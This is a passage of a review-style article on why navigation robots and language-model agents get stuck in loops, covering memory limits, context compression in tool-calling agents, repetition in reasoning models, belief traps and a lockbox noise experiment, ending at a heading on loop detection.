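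Memory matters far more when the agent can't see. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents, giving them only the goal's location and their own position and heading. With a recurrent network for memory, these agents reached 95.1% of goals in unfamiliar houses, about as many as an agent with a depth camera. Their routes were less efficient, scoring 62.9% against 83.0% on a measure that compares each route with the shortest one and counts failures as zero. A Bug algorithm given the better direction to turn at each wall reached every goal but scored only 46% on the same measure.

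Wijmans and colleagues then limited the memory by giving the trained network only its last k observations. With k = 1, it almost never reached the goal. Such an agent can't detect that it has hit a wall, because it has no earlier position to compare with its present one. Performance kept improving up to about 1,000 steps of memory, in which the agent travels 89 metres on average.

This test may make memory seem more necessary than it is, because the network had learned to navigate with unlimited memory. Wijmans and colleagues therefore trained other agents with limited memory from the start. These did better than the agents whose memory was limited only during testing, but even those with 256 steps of memory, the most the researchers could feasibly train, did not match agents with unlimited memory.

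### Remembering a blocked path

A robot may recover from a collision and still return to the same dead end later. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Contact-Consistent Learning of Persistent Route Memory for Blind Legged Navigation*, using a simulated four-legged robot with no camera or range sensor. The robot walks into a blocked branch, backs out and later has to choose the open branch at the junction. In a harder version, it makes a longer detour before choosing.

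| What the robot retains after the collision | Chooses the open branch | Succeeds in the harder version | Repeated collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | 0% | 94.8 |
| Half a second of history, for a reflex | 5% | 0% | 61.8 |
| A short window | 86% | 20% | 43.4 |
| Ordinary recurrent memory | 93% | 57% | 25.8 |
| Recurrent memory trained to record contacts | 100% | 95% | 12.9 |

The two recurrent networks had the same capacity but learned differently. In training, a teacher program saw a map showing only the walls the robot had touched and the ground it had covered. The more successful network had to reproduce the teacher's summary of this map at every step.

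Giving the teacher the full map improved the teacher's performance but reduced the robot's success at the junction from 100% to 81%. The teacher's decisions then depended on walls that the robot had no information about. On a real robot, the network trained to record contacts succeeded in 87% of 30 trials, compared with 33% for ordinary recurrent memory and 7% for the reflex.

Exploration can require much less memory. *Remember Where You Walk* (Magnus, Bohlinger and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of memory in a four-legged robot that had 70 seconds to visit as many of a maze's 25 cells as possible. With each kind, the robot visited a similar share of the cells, between 65% and 83% on average, even when its network received only the last ten observations.

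Only the network that stored information by location learned the layout of the maze. Robots using the other networks lost track of where they had been and sometimes circled walls. They still did well, perhaps because every network received an estimate of the robot's position and so could tell similar-looking places apart. The comparison did not include a robot with no memory.

### How well does the theory fit?

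The recurrence proof assumes a finite number of states, but a robot's position can vary continuously, so it may never return to exactly the same state. This makes little difference in the U, because the forces keep bringing the robot back to the same small area. The rest of the theory fits well, since robots without memory fail almost completely when their sensors can't distinguish a blocked path from an open one, and do much better when the view contains the information they need.

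The theory is less informative about robots that have memory but use it badly. CARMEL's grid recorded obstacles, yet the robot could still get trapped because its steering rule only added up forces. *CORE Planner* (2026) describes a similar problem in robots that plan from a map of what they have seen so far. If the planner ignores the robot's past movements, its evaluation of the options can change from one step to the next, so the robot goes back and forth and may never discover a door behind it. The proposed solution is to give the planner a memory of past actions. A perfect planner would not need this, but practical planners use shortcuts, as QMDP does.

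It is also unclear how much memory contributed to the older methods' success. ACBARR combines a record of its movements with random pushes and randomly drawn settings, and none of the dead-end tests removed only the record. The combination still makes sense, because constant strong noise makes a robot's path jagged even where the way is clear, while ACBARR can use its record to detect that it is stuck and reduce the noise when it no longer needs it.

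## Do language-model agents loop because they lose their record?

A tool-calling agent usually adds every thought, tool call and result to its context, so a long enough task fills the context window. *MEMENTO* (2026) notes that larger windows only postpone the problem, and that models make poorer use of long inputs.

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines rolling summaries, which a language model writes whenever the context exceeds a set number of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each summary is based on the previous one and whatever has happened since, so a detail left out of one is missing from all later ones unless the agent finds it again. Summaries can also introduce mistakes. In some of the paper's runs, a summary gave the wrong name for a variable, and the agent's code then failed.

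Other harnesses drop the oldest steps. Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus (2026), in *The Context Gathering Decision Process*, treat the remaining text as the agent's belief state, which becomes less accurate as steps disappear. Their example is a coding agent that keeps reopening the same file and switching between the same explanations for a bug.

If a summary doesn't mention that the agent has opened a file, the agent can't tell that it has, and may well open it again.

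Chen and colleagues derive a minimum for how often an agent repeats itself after compression. If each action it then takes has a probability of at least δ of being a repeat, an agent that takes W such actions on average must repeat itself at least δW times on average. With δ = 0.1, it can average less than one repeat per task only if it takes fewer than ten of these actions on average. To take more actions without more repeats, it needs a better way to tell new actions from old ones.

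### Loop rates with and without compression

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of compressing an agent's history in CodeGym, a benchmark that turns coding problems into tasks an agent solves by calling tools. Their main agent was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, which had 30 turns per task. When the history grew too long, the harness kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and the model summarised everything in between. The model was told to keep exact values, results and executed actions in the summary.

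With the full history, 29.0% of runs contained a loop. This rose to 51.0% when the harness summarised old messages at 8,192 tokens, 57.3% at 4,096 and 64.7% at 2,048. When it dropped old messages at 4,096 tokens without summarising them, 65.3% of runs contained a loop.

At 4,096 tokens, compression raised the share of the agent's actions that were exact repeats with the same result from 6.6% to 24.8%. Looser forms of repetition, such as calling the same tool with slightly different arguments, became at most about a fifth more common, and some became rarer.

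The extra loops were repeats of calls that the harness had already replaced with a summary. In 25.2% of the compressed runs, the agent repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in its context, which is close to the 29.0% loop rate with the full history. In another 32.1%, it repeated only summarized calls.

Results for other models were mixed:

| Model | Loop rate with full history | Loop rate with summaries |
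|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% |

The Qwen and Llama models summarised at 4,096 tokens. The Gemini models had shorter runs, so Chen and colleagues lowered their limit to 1,400.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the paper's main comparison shows a much larger increase, from 21.3% to 61.9%. But the 61.9% covers only runs long enough to trigger compression, and long runs contain more loops anyway. On the same 139 tasks without compression, the loop rate was 33.1%, so compression roughly doubled it. This may still overstate the effect, because looping makes a run longer and so more likely to trigger compression. The table's comparison across all 300 tasks avoids this bias but includes many short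 runs that compression never affected.

The two-point difference for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite could easily be chance, and Llama-3.1-8B looped equally often with or without its record. Perhaps Llama makes little use of its record even when it has one, but Chen and colleagues tested this directly only for Qwen3-8B.

### Removing the record of one call

Compression changes many things at once, so the loop rates alone can't show that missing records cause repetition. Chen and colleagues therefore took 300 histories from 253 CodeGym tasks. Each history ended just after compression, when the agent was about to choose its next action. They selected the histories before testing the model on them, and included some from runs that later looped and some from runs that didn't.

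They made two versions of each history, one with the most recent completed tool call and its result and one without them. They sampled the agent's next action eight times from each version of each history, for 2,400 samples per version. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Weighting the histories to match how often runs loop in practice gives a similar difference, 44.3 percentage points.

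A second experiment tested whether the exact wording of the record matters. At 150 points where the agent had looped, it repeated the call in 15.3% of samples with the original record and 17.6% when a one-line statement of the call and its result replaced that record. With no record, it repeated the call in 43.3%. The contexts were all the same length, so the difference was not due to a shorter text.

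A third experiment compared deleting the record with going back to before the agent had made the call. It used another 150 points where the agent had looped and 80 where a retry was reasonable because the same call had previously returned a different result. The table shows how often the agent chose the call.

| What the agent could read | Where it had looped | Where a retry was reasonable |
|---|---|---|
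| History before it first made the call | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| The same, plus a note that it had proposed the call but not run it | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| The same, with the note also giving the result | 29.0% | 20.6% |
| Full history with the record of the call | 16.5% | 51.7% |
| Full history without that record | 53.3% | 64.8% |

Deleting the record took the agent about two-thirds of the way back to its behaviour before the call. The rest of the history probably still contained some signs of what it had done. The agent's behaviour changed when the record included the call's result, but not when it showed only that the agent had proposed the call.

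The record also helped the agent tell a pointless repeat from a sensible retry. With the record, it was about three times as likely to repeat a call where a retry was reasonable as where it had looped, but the two rates were much closer without it.

These experiments show that a missing record can cause repetition, but the 48.8% figure does not estimate how often agents repeat themselves in ordinary compressed runs. The harness keeps the six latest messages, roughly three calls with their results. Compression would therefore usually preserve the record that Chen and colleagues removed in the main experiment, and agents would normally lose the record of older calls instead.

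### From one repeat to many

A simple model shows how much the difference could matter over several steps. Suppose that an agent has just made a call and repeats it each time with the same probability q. The chance of at least one repeat is q, the chance of at least two in a row is q², and so on. The average number of repeats before it does something else is

q + q² + q³ + … = q/(1 − q)

The average number of repeats is 0.03 with the record (q = 0.033) and 0.95 without it (q = 0.488). The chance of at least five repeats in a row is about 4 in 100 million with the record and nearly 3 in 100 without it.

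In real runs, q may change. Each repeat leaves a new record in the context, so if the agent lacked the record only once, q would fall back to 0.033 after the first repeat, and the average would be about 0.5 repeats instead of 0.95. A later summary could remove the new record and raise q again.

The compressed Qwen3-8B runs that looped contained 6.5 repeated actions on average. Under the constant-q model without a record, a streak averages about two repeats once it has started. The real runs must therefore have had several streaks, longer streaks, or both.

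Repetition also became more common as runs went on. With summaries, 4.1% of actions in the first five steps were repeats, compared with 42.8% in steps 16 to 20. With the full history, the share rose from 2.3% to 13.9%. Some increase is expected, because agents have more earlier calls to repeat at later steps and runs that are going well often finish before step 16.

### Evidence from other studies of compression

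Min and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect with a different model, MiniMax-M3, in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps that an agent controls through code. At 590 points where the harness had compressed the history, they restored the apps to the same state and let the agent continue for up to five actions with either the original text of its recent steps or the new summary.

In 4,640 continuations, the summary led to about 11 more failed calls and 3 more repeated calls per 100 on the first action after compression. The increase in repeated calls was larger on the second action.

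Some of these repeats after compression may have been sensible attempts to recover lost information rather than signs that the agent was stuck. If a summary omits an order number, for example, asking the app for it again is a good way to get it back. The repeat still counts as a loop because the agent received the same result earlier in the run, even though that result is no longer in its context.

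Lost facts may explain only part of the looping. In AppWorld, dropping the oldest messages worked as well as summarising them, or slightly better, at limits of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens, even though dropping them discards most of the earlier history. Summaries did much better only at the tightest limit, where agents solved 72.8% of tasks with summaries and 42.2% when the oldest messages were dropped.

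Min and colleagues suggest that a summary can make it harder for the agent to tell where it is in the task, because the summary replaces a sequence of actions and results with a general account of progress. They tested this at the last decision before the end of a run, with a limit of 2,000 tokens. The agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples with a summary, 66.6% with the full history and 77.2% with only the most recent messages. An agent that doesn't recognise it has finished may start redoing its work. The experiments can't show whether the summaries left something out, described progress wrongly, or contained information the model failed to use.

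Most individual compressions do little harm. A follow-up paper by Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, compared continuations with and without compression at 197 points in agents' runs, using nine of each per point. Compression lengthened the rest of the run on average at 151 points, but by more than five steps at only 12. It lowered the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points at 11 points.

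The follow-up also tested MiniMax-M3 and a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, three times on each of 90 tasks. As the limit got tighter, the share of tasks solved in all three runs fell much faster than the share solved at least once. So compression mainly made the agents less reliable, though they could still solve most tasks some of the time. The follow-up counted extra steps, not repeated calls, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5.6 Luna loops.

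*Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) tested whether an agent does worse because it loses its plan. The agent, Llama-3.1-70B, played ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. It succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history, but in only 22.0% when the harness kept its instructions and the four latest messages. Keeping the plan as well did not help; the agent then succeeded in 20.7% of runs.

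Mehta and Datta did not count loops, and they warn against attributing the drop to the missing plan, because the harness also removed actions and observations. Their result does fit the CodeGym experiment, in which a note about a proposed call did not discourage the agent from making it. An agent needs a record of what it has already done as well as a plan.

### How common is looping?

Repetition was already a problem for early language-model agents. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments and found that tasks most often went unfinished because the agent reached the limit on turns, a category that also included runs where the agent repeated its output for many turns. This category accounted for 82.5% of runs on lateral-thinking puzzles and 67.9% on questions about a knowledge graph, but only 8.0% on database tasks. An agent can run out of turns without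 repeating itself, so these percentages don't measure how often agents looped, but Chen and colleagues describe repetition as the main reason that agents reached the limit.

The AgentBench harness kept only about 3,500 tokens of history and always used the model's most likely output. This made the agents nearly deterministic policies with a fixed window of history, and such policies can get stuck in cycles.

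In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a classification of failures in systems where several language-model agents work together. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), MAST has 14 types of failure and draws on more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven frameworks. *LumiMAS* (2025) lists step repetition and loss of conversation history as separate MAST types. The categories alone don't show how often lost history leads to repetition.

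More recent studies also find repetition, though they measure it differently. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used MAST to classify three models' failures, and step repetition was the most common type for each. In *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026), getting stuck midway accounted for about 42% to 49% of failures by web agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma. That category includes loops but also other kinds of poor planning.

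Chen and colleagues found that the loop rate of Qwen3-8B ranged from 22.4% on a web-research benchmark to 96.5% in simulated science experiments. The benchmarks used different rules for counting a repeat, so the figures are not directly comparable. A more capable model does not always loop less. In CodeGym with the full history, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped less than the two lighter Gemini models, but Qwen3-14B looped more than Qwen3-8B.

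### Do loops cause failure?

Runs with loops fail more often. Chen and colleagues found this in all six Qwen and Gemini models for which they compared failure rates in CodeGym with compression:

| Model | Failure rate with a loop | Failure rate without a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 68% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41% | 13% |
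| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 12% |

Loops could cause failure by using up turns. Qwen3-8B took 10.5 more actions on average in runs with loops, a large part of its 30-turn budget. But task difficulty could also produce the link between loops and failure, even if loops did no harm. An agent takes more steps on a hard task, which gives it more chances to repeat itself, and it is also more likely to fail. The gap may be especially wide for Gemini 3.1 Pro because a strong model loops mainly on the tasks it finds hardest.

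A loop may also result from an earlier mistake. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. The most common mistakes were invalid actions, but most of these resulted from earlier errors in reasoning or planning. If a loop also starts with such an error, stopping the loop won't fix the error.

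Some kinds of repetition are more common in successful runs than in failed ones. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, step repetition appeared in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. In CodeGym with the full history, calls that closely resembled an earlier one were also more common in solved tasks, but exact loops were more common in failed tasks.

A better test is to reduce looping and see whether agents succeed more often. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to avoid loops, its loop rate in compressed runs fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate hardly changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. For this model, loops mostly wasted steps on tasks it would have failed anyway. Similar training raised the success rates of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B by about seven percentage points each. Loops may have caused some of these larger models' failures, unless the training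 also improved their choices in other ways.

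## Why do agents that keep their full record still repeat themselves?

Missing records can't fully explain looping. In CodeGym, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history. After compression, in 25.2% of runs, it repeated a call that was still in its context word for word. When Chen and colleagues added a ledger of tried actions to the summaries, the loop rate was 62.7%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary summaries.

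The recurrence proof doesn't explain these loops either, because it applies to an agent that returns to an earlier state. An agent with its full history never does, since its transcript gets longer at every step. To repeat a call, the model has to choose the same action in response to a different text. A few lines of code could check whether a call is already in the transcript, but a language model only assigns probabilities to what it might write next. Nothing guarantees that a record of a call will lower the probability of repeating it enough to prevent a loop.

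Chen and colleagues examined 250 points where Qwen3-8B had looped, comparing the probability it gave the repeated call with the probability it gave the action that later ended the loop. The action that ended the loop was more probable at 49.6% of the points, so the model had almost no overall preference between the two.

Much of the evidence on possible causes comes from reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. Unlike an agent repeating a tool call, a reasoning model in a loop repeats its own text. But it can read everything it has written so far, so a missing record can't explain the repetition.

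### Falling back on an easy action

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight reasoning models on problems from AIME, a US high-school mathematics contest. A response counted as looping if the same short passage appeared at least 20 times. All nine models looped at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token. Several of them are students, meaning they were trained to imitate the written reasoning of a larger teacher model.

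| Model | Responses with a loop at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B, a student of QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B, a student of QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Pipis and colleagues see errors in learning as a key cause of looping, because a student that had learned perfectly would loop no more often than its teacher. Most models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest third of problems and 13% of those to the easiest third. The two Phi-4 models were an exception, because they often found the answer and then kept repeating that they would write it down.

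On a problem about six two-letter words made from the letters A to L, OpenThinker3-1.5B began well, then restated over and over that each word has its letters in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text off where the final loop began and had both this student model and its teacher continue from there. At temperature 0, the student got stuck in all five of its attempts and the teacher in none of its five. At temperature 0.7, each model made 50 attempts, and GPT-5, checking the continuations, found a key insight in one of the student's and 34 of the teacher's. Both models continued from the same text, so a difference in the record can't explain the difference in their results.

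The proposed explanation is that a step that makes progress can be hard to learn, while restating earlier work is easy. Suppose there are n equally common kinds of situation, each with a different right action. The teacher takes the right action with probability 1 − p and an easy action, such as restating earlier work, with probability p. A student that can't tell the situations apart does best in training by matching the teacher's average behavior across them. It gives the easy action probability p and each of the n right actions probability (1 − p)/n.

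With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher takes the right action 70% of the time. The student gives that action a probability of 14% and the easy one 30%, so at temperature 0 it always takes the easy action. At the same p, three indistinguishable situations are enough to cause this.

Pipis and colleagues tested the idea by training a small model from scratch on a puzzle. The model reads a list of links in a network, along with a starting point and a goal. The start leads to a junction with five branches, and the goal is at the end of one of them. In the training examples, a walker moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 at each step and otherwise jumps back to the start.

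The list of links shows which branch is right, whether the branches are long or short, but the model has to trace the whole branch to find out, and it didn't learn to do this for long branches. At temperature 0, it mostly went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of runs, while picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%. With shorter branches, it learned to choose the right one and almost always reached the goal.

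### Making the same choice on every visit

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the puzzle, the walker picks one of the five branches at random and follows it to the end. If the goal isn't there, the walker returns to the start and picks again.

The trained model gave each branch a probability close to 20%, but small errors made it prefer some branches, and these preferences often persisted between visits. Its first choice stayed the same from one visit to the next about 80% of the time. At temperature 0, it took its most frequent branch nearly 12 times per run on average and reached the goal in 44% of runs. Its second choice also stayed the same 60% of the time. A model at temperature 0 never acts on its second choice, so the trained model wasn't simply copying its last move.

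The walker in these examples has no memory, since it is as likely to pick a branch it has just tried as a new one. A model that imitated it perfectly would ignore its record. Picking at random takes an average of five tries, compared with three when never repeating a branch. When Pipis and colleagues trained the model on walks that slightly favoured untried branches, it never revisited a branch at temperature 0 and always reached the goal. The model could use its record, but it had to learn this from examples.

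OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on a counting problem. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake. It repeated this cycle several times with every failed attempt still in its context.

### How a loop keeps itself going

Once a model has started repeating itself, stopping can become harder. Xu and colleagues, among others, saw this in 2022 in earlier language models, which became more confident in a passage as they repeated it. Pipis and colleagues found the same in reasoning models.

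In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of models while they looped. They wrote 700 problems of types that tend to cause loops, including long divisions, square roots to many digits, path planning and logical paradoxes. The models looped either by writing the same digits endlessly or by repeating statements. Statement loops were common in some reasoning models but rare in models without reasoning training. Overall loop rates ranged from about 5% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 62% for a small distilled model.

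Statement loops typically began when the model couldn't solve a problem but kept working on it, starting sentence after sentence with words such as "But" and "Wait". It repeated the same few ideas in different words before it repeated any sentence verbatim. Once verbatim repetition began, the model assigned each next token a probability of almost 1, and its internal activations became nearly identical from one repetition to the next.

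Duan and colleagues attribute this persistence to attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it predicts the next one. Most of the weight goes to the beginning of the text and to the most recent tokens. When the recent text is all repetition, the repetition gets more weight, which makes the model more likely to continue it. Measured attention to repeated text rises as the loop goes on, but this alone doesn't prove that attention causes the loop.

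Continuing a loop can also be a sensible prediction. Language models learn to predict text, and a text that has repeated itself many times will probably do so again. Pipis and colleagues demonstrated this in the first version of their puzzle, where they made about one training example in a thousand loop endlessly between the start and the junction.

An ordinary walker makes this round trip with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and makes five in a row about once in 2,450 attempts. So a walk that has made five round trips is about two and a half times as likely to be one of the rare loops as an ordinary walk, and the best prediction is another round trip. The model trained on this mixture became increasingly likely to turn back as a loop continued. Without the looping examples in training, that probability stayed roughly constant, so in this puzzle repetition reinforced itself only when the training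 data contained loops.

A failed call in an agent's record is evidence that the call doesn't work. But an agent acts by predicting text, and the failed call is also an example of what the agent does, so having it in the record can make the agent more likely to repeat it.

Repeated wording is probably not the main cause of repeated tool calls. If it were, discouraging the model from reusing tokens should make loops rarer, but when Chen and colleagues applied a standard repetition penalty to Qwen3-8B with compressed histories, its loop rate rose from 57.3% to 65.7%. The test is crude because the penalty also applies to tool names and other tokens that the agent has good reason to reuse.

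Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict the AIME results. But from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B in their study, statement loops fell from 10.4% to 4.3% of responses, while numerical loops rose from 18.9% to 26.4%. The AIME examples resemble statement loops, so the two studies may agree more than they appear to.

### Old entries in a long history

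An entry in the record may also lose influence as the history grows. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B at points where it had repeated a call. The agent chose the repeated call in 16.5% of samples with the full history, but in only 4.9% when the history ended just after it had first made the call. Part of this difference may come from selecting only points where the agent had repeated a call.

Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes an agent playing the video game Pokémon that tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans once its context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens. The observation didn't come from a controlled experiment, but it fits the idea that a long record can act as a set of examples to copy.

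### Belief traps

An agent can also draw the wrong conclusions from a complete record. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied tasks where an agent has to find something out by asking questions, such as guessing a secret number. They modeled these tasks as POMDPs whose hidden state stays the same. A language model's belief about that state is only implicit in its reasoning, and the way it updates that belief can depart from Bayes' rule.

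The paper measures the distance between a belief b and the truth by

Ψ(b) = −log b(s*)

where b(s*) is the probability that the agent gives to the true state s*. Ψ is zero when the agent is certain of the truth and grows as the truth seems less likely to it.

The main assumption is that an agent further from the truth makes larger mistakes. Above some value of Ψ, each update leaves Ψ higher on average than Bayes' rule would, by at least mΨ − c, where m is positive and c is a constant. One answer can bring only limited progress, so once Ψ is high enough, the errors cancel it out. From then on, Ψ no longer falls on average, however many questions the agent asks. Zou and colleagues call this a belief trap.

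Suppose a coding agent is 99% sure that a bug is in file A, but it is in file B. If the bug were in file A, a check would miss it one time in ten. By Bayes' rule, one check that finds nothing should lower the agent's belief in file A from 0.99 to 0.91, and a second should lower it to 0.50. Ψ would fall from 4.6 to 2.4 and then to 0.7, and the agent would soon look at file B. But if the agent dismisses every failed check as an oversight, it stays 99% sure and keeps checking file A, even though all the failed checks are in its context.

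An agent in a belief trap may choose sensibly given what it believes, whereas the QMDP agent that waited forever outside the tiger's door had a perfect belief and used it badly.

The theorem depends on the assumption that errors grow with Ψ. Zou and colleagues checked this on a task where the agent estimates a user's taste in films, and it held for both sizes of Qwen2.5 that they tested. An agent can also be in a belief trap without repeating itself exactly, since it can ask a different useless question every time and make no progress.

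### Advice that has lost its conditions

Some agents also carry lessons from one task to the next. After each task, a language model turns what happened into short lessons, which it revises as more tasks come in. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that repeated revision can make these lessons worse than having none.

One experiment tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles it had already solved without any stored advice. The model wrote lessons from the puzzles' correct solutions, rewriting the lessons after each solution. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the puzzles when given the lessons. When it instead wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. Both sets of lessons came from the same solutions, so the repeated rewriting caused the drop.

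Newer agents that managed their own lessons had the same problem. With GPT-5.5, accuracy on a stream of such puzzles rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% by step 400. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%.

According to Zhang and colleagues, one cause is that a revision can drop the conditions under which a lesson applies. This could produce a loop. Suppose an agent learns to retry failed calls when its connection is unreliable. If a later revision leaves out the condition about the connection, the agent will also retry calls that can never succeed. The accuracy figures don't show how many of the failures were such loops.

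In several of the benchmarks, keeping the original records of past tasks worked about as well as keeping the lessons. An agent that can read the whole episode can see why the retry made sense.

### The lockbox experiment

If an agent uses its record well, false observations should only hurt its performance. But if it gets stuck because it keeps responding to accurate feedback in the same way, false observations might help by disrupting the pattern.

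*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) tested this with a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four movable joints. Each joint has two positions, and whether it can move depends on the positions of the others. The agent succeeds when it moves the target joint. To do this, it has to work out the dependencies from the results of its earlier actions, which implies that it can still read those results.

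The study began with OpenAI's o1 directing a real robot arm, with 10 trials for each type of input and up to 20 actions per trial. The model's success rate reached 80% whether it received colour images, images with depth information or an exact list of joint positions. It took 11 actions to reach that rate with colour images and 15 with the exact list. A simple strategy based on human behaviour, which also used the exact list, solved every trial.

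When given plain images, o1 misjudged the result of an action about 22% of the time, compared with 5% when given the exact list. Zenkri and Brock suspected that some of these mistakes helped.

They therefore built a simulation with no images, where GPT-4o read the joint positions as text. With a set probability, the program reported the opposite of what the last action had done, without changing the state of the lockbox. They ran 30 trials at each of seven noise levels from 0% to 60%, 210 in total.

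Without noise, GPT-4o succeeded in 23.3% of trials. Its success rate peaked at 40% noise, at about 2.85 times that level, or about 20 trials out of 30 instead of 7, and then fell again. At 50% noise, a report would be no better than a coin toss, so even at 40% the agent learned very little from each one, and better evidence can't explain the improvement.

Zenkri and Brock propose that noise breaks up loops. When a joint is blocked, an accurate report shows the same positions as before, so nothing in it prompts the agent to try something else. A false report changes what the agent reads and may lead it to a different joint. They counted an action loop whenever a sequence of three or more actions occurred at least twice in a trial. About 80% of trials without noise had a loop. The share was lowest at 40% noise, about 26% below the share without noise. Success was less common where loops were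 more common (correlation −0.69).

Noise has a large effect on success, but the evidence that loops are the reason is weak. An agent that chose among four joints at random for 20 actions would repeat some sequence of three in roughly three trials out of four, so this definition counts many repeats that have nothing to do with being stuck. With only 10 random actions, the chance of such a repeat drops below one in five. Because a trial that ends early in success has less time to contain a loop, loops would correlate negatively with success even if they did no harm.

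The study is also small and used old models from a single company. The robot trials and the simulation used different models, and Zenkri and Brock treat the simulation as evidence for a plausible mechanism, not as a direct explanation of what the robot did.

Noise doesn't generally help agents. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) tested five kinds of noise in the results of tool calls. On its in-store tasks, incomplete results lowered the success rate of GPT-4.1 from 59% to 13% and that of GPT-5.2 from 65% to 42%. Redundant results made no difference, and no kind of noise raised either model's score. GPT-4o probably gained from noise in the lockbox because it used accurate reports so poorly.

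### Does a higher temperature help?

Raising the temperature makes the agent's choices more random while leaving its observations accurate. In the AIME tests, a higher temperature largely removed the loops, but the OpenThinker students still wrote longer responses than their teacher, which suggests that they were wandering instead of looping.

The branching puzzle shows when randomness is enough. When the model had only slight preferences among the branches, every higher temperature that Pipis and colleagues tested raised its success rate from 44% to about 99%. At temperature 1, its walks were as short as those of a perfect learner. Randomness helped less when the model couldn't work out the right branch, because sampling got it past the junction without making it better at choosing. Even after training on walks that sometimes explored wrong branches, the model reached the goal in only 72%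 of runs at temperature 1, and its walks averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

Duan and colleagues also found fewer loops at higher temperatures, but numerical loops persisted even at temperature 1. They warn that a high temperature can make reasoning less accurate, which is a serious drawback in long calculations.

For tool-calling agents, raising the temperature can even appear to increase looping. When Chen and colleagues raised the temperature of Qwen3-8B from 0 to 0.7 with compressed histories, its loop rate rose from 57.3% to 63.3%. Its success rate also rose, from 25.1% to 29.3%.

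This may be partly because the studies count different things. A response in the AIME tests had to repeat a passage 20 times to count as looping, whereas a single repeated call is enough in CodeGym. Suppose one agent gets permanently stuck in 30% of its runs and never repeats itself in the others, while another takes 20 steps per run and has a 5% chance of repeating itself at each step. If one repeat counts as looping, the first agent's loop rate is 30% and the second's is 64%, although the second averages only one repeat per run. Randomness can therefore raise the loop rate even as the agent gets more done, by replacing a few endless loops with many brief ones.

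### Which of these causes are forms of partial observability?

To find out why an agent keeps repeating itself, we can ask whether an ideal reasoner with the same context would also get stuck. If so, the context lacks something the agent needs. Otherwise, the model is using its context badly.

A lesson that omits the conditions it was learned under can leave the agent without information it needs. The lesson is the same for a dropped connection and a permanent fault, so an agent with nothing else to go on can't tell them apart. Adding the original episode to the context could solve the problem.

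An agent in a belief trap would escape if it applied Bayes' rule to the record it already has, so the partial observability of its world isn't what keeps it stuck. Similarly, a simple strategy solved every robot trial of the lockbox from the exact list of positions. Self-reinforcing repetition is the least like a memory problem because the record is part of the cause, and an agent might stop more easily if it could no longer see its repeated text.

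Hard-to-learn actions are a borderline case. A model that responds the same way to five different contexts behaves like an agent that gets the same observation in five different states. The formula that gives each right action a probability of (1 − p)/n averages over situations the learner can't tell apart, much like Q-learning's blended estimates under aliasing. Random choice helps in both cases for the same reason. But the agent needs more information, whereas the model must learn to use information it already has.

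## How can a loop be detected and stopped while an agent runs?

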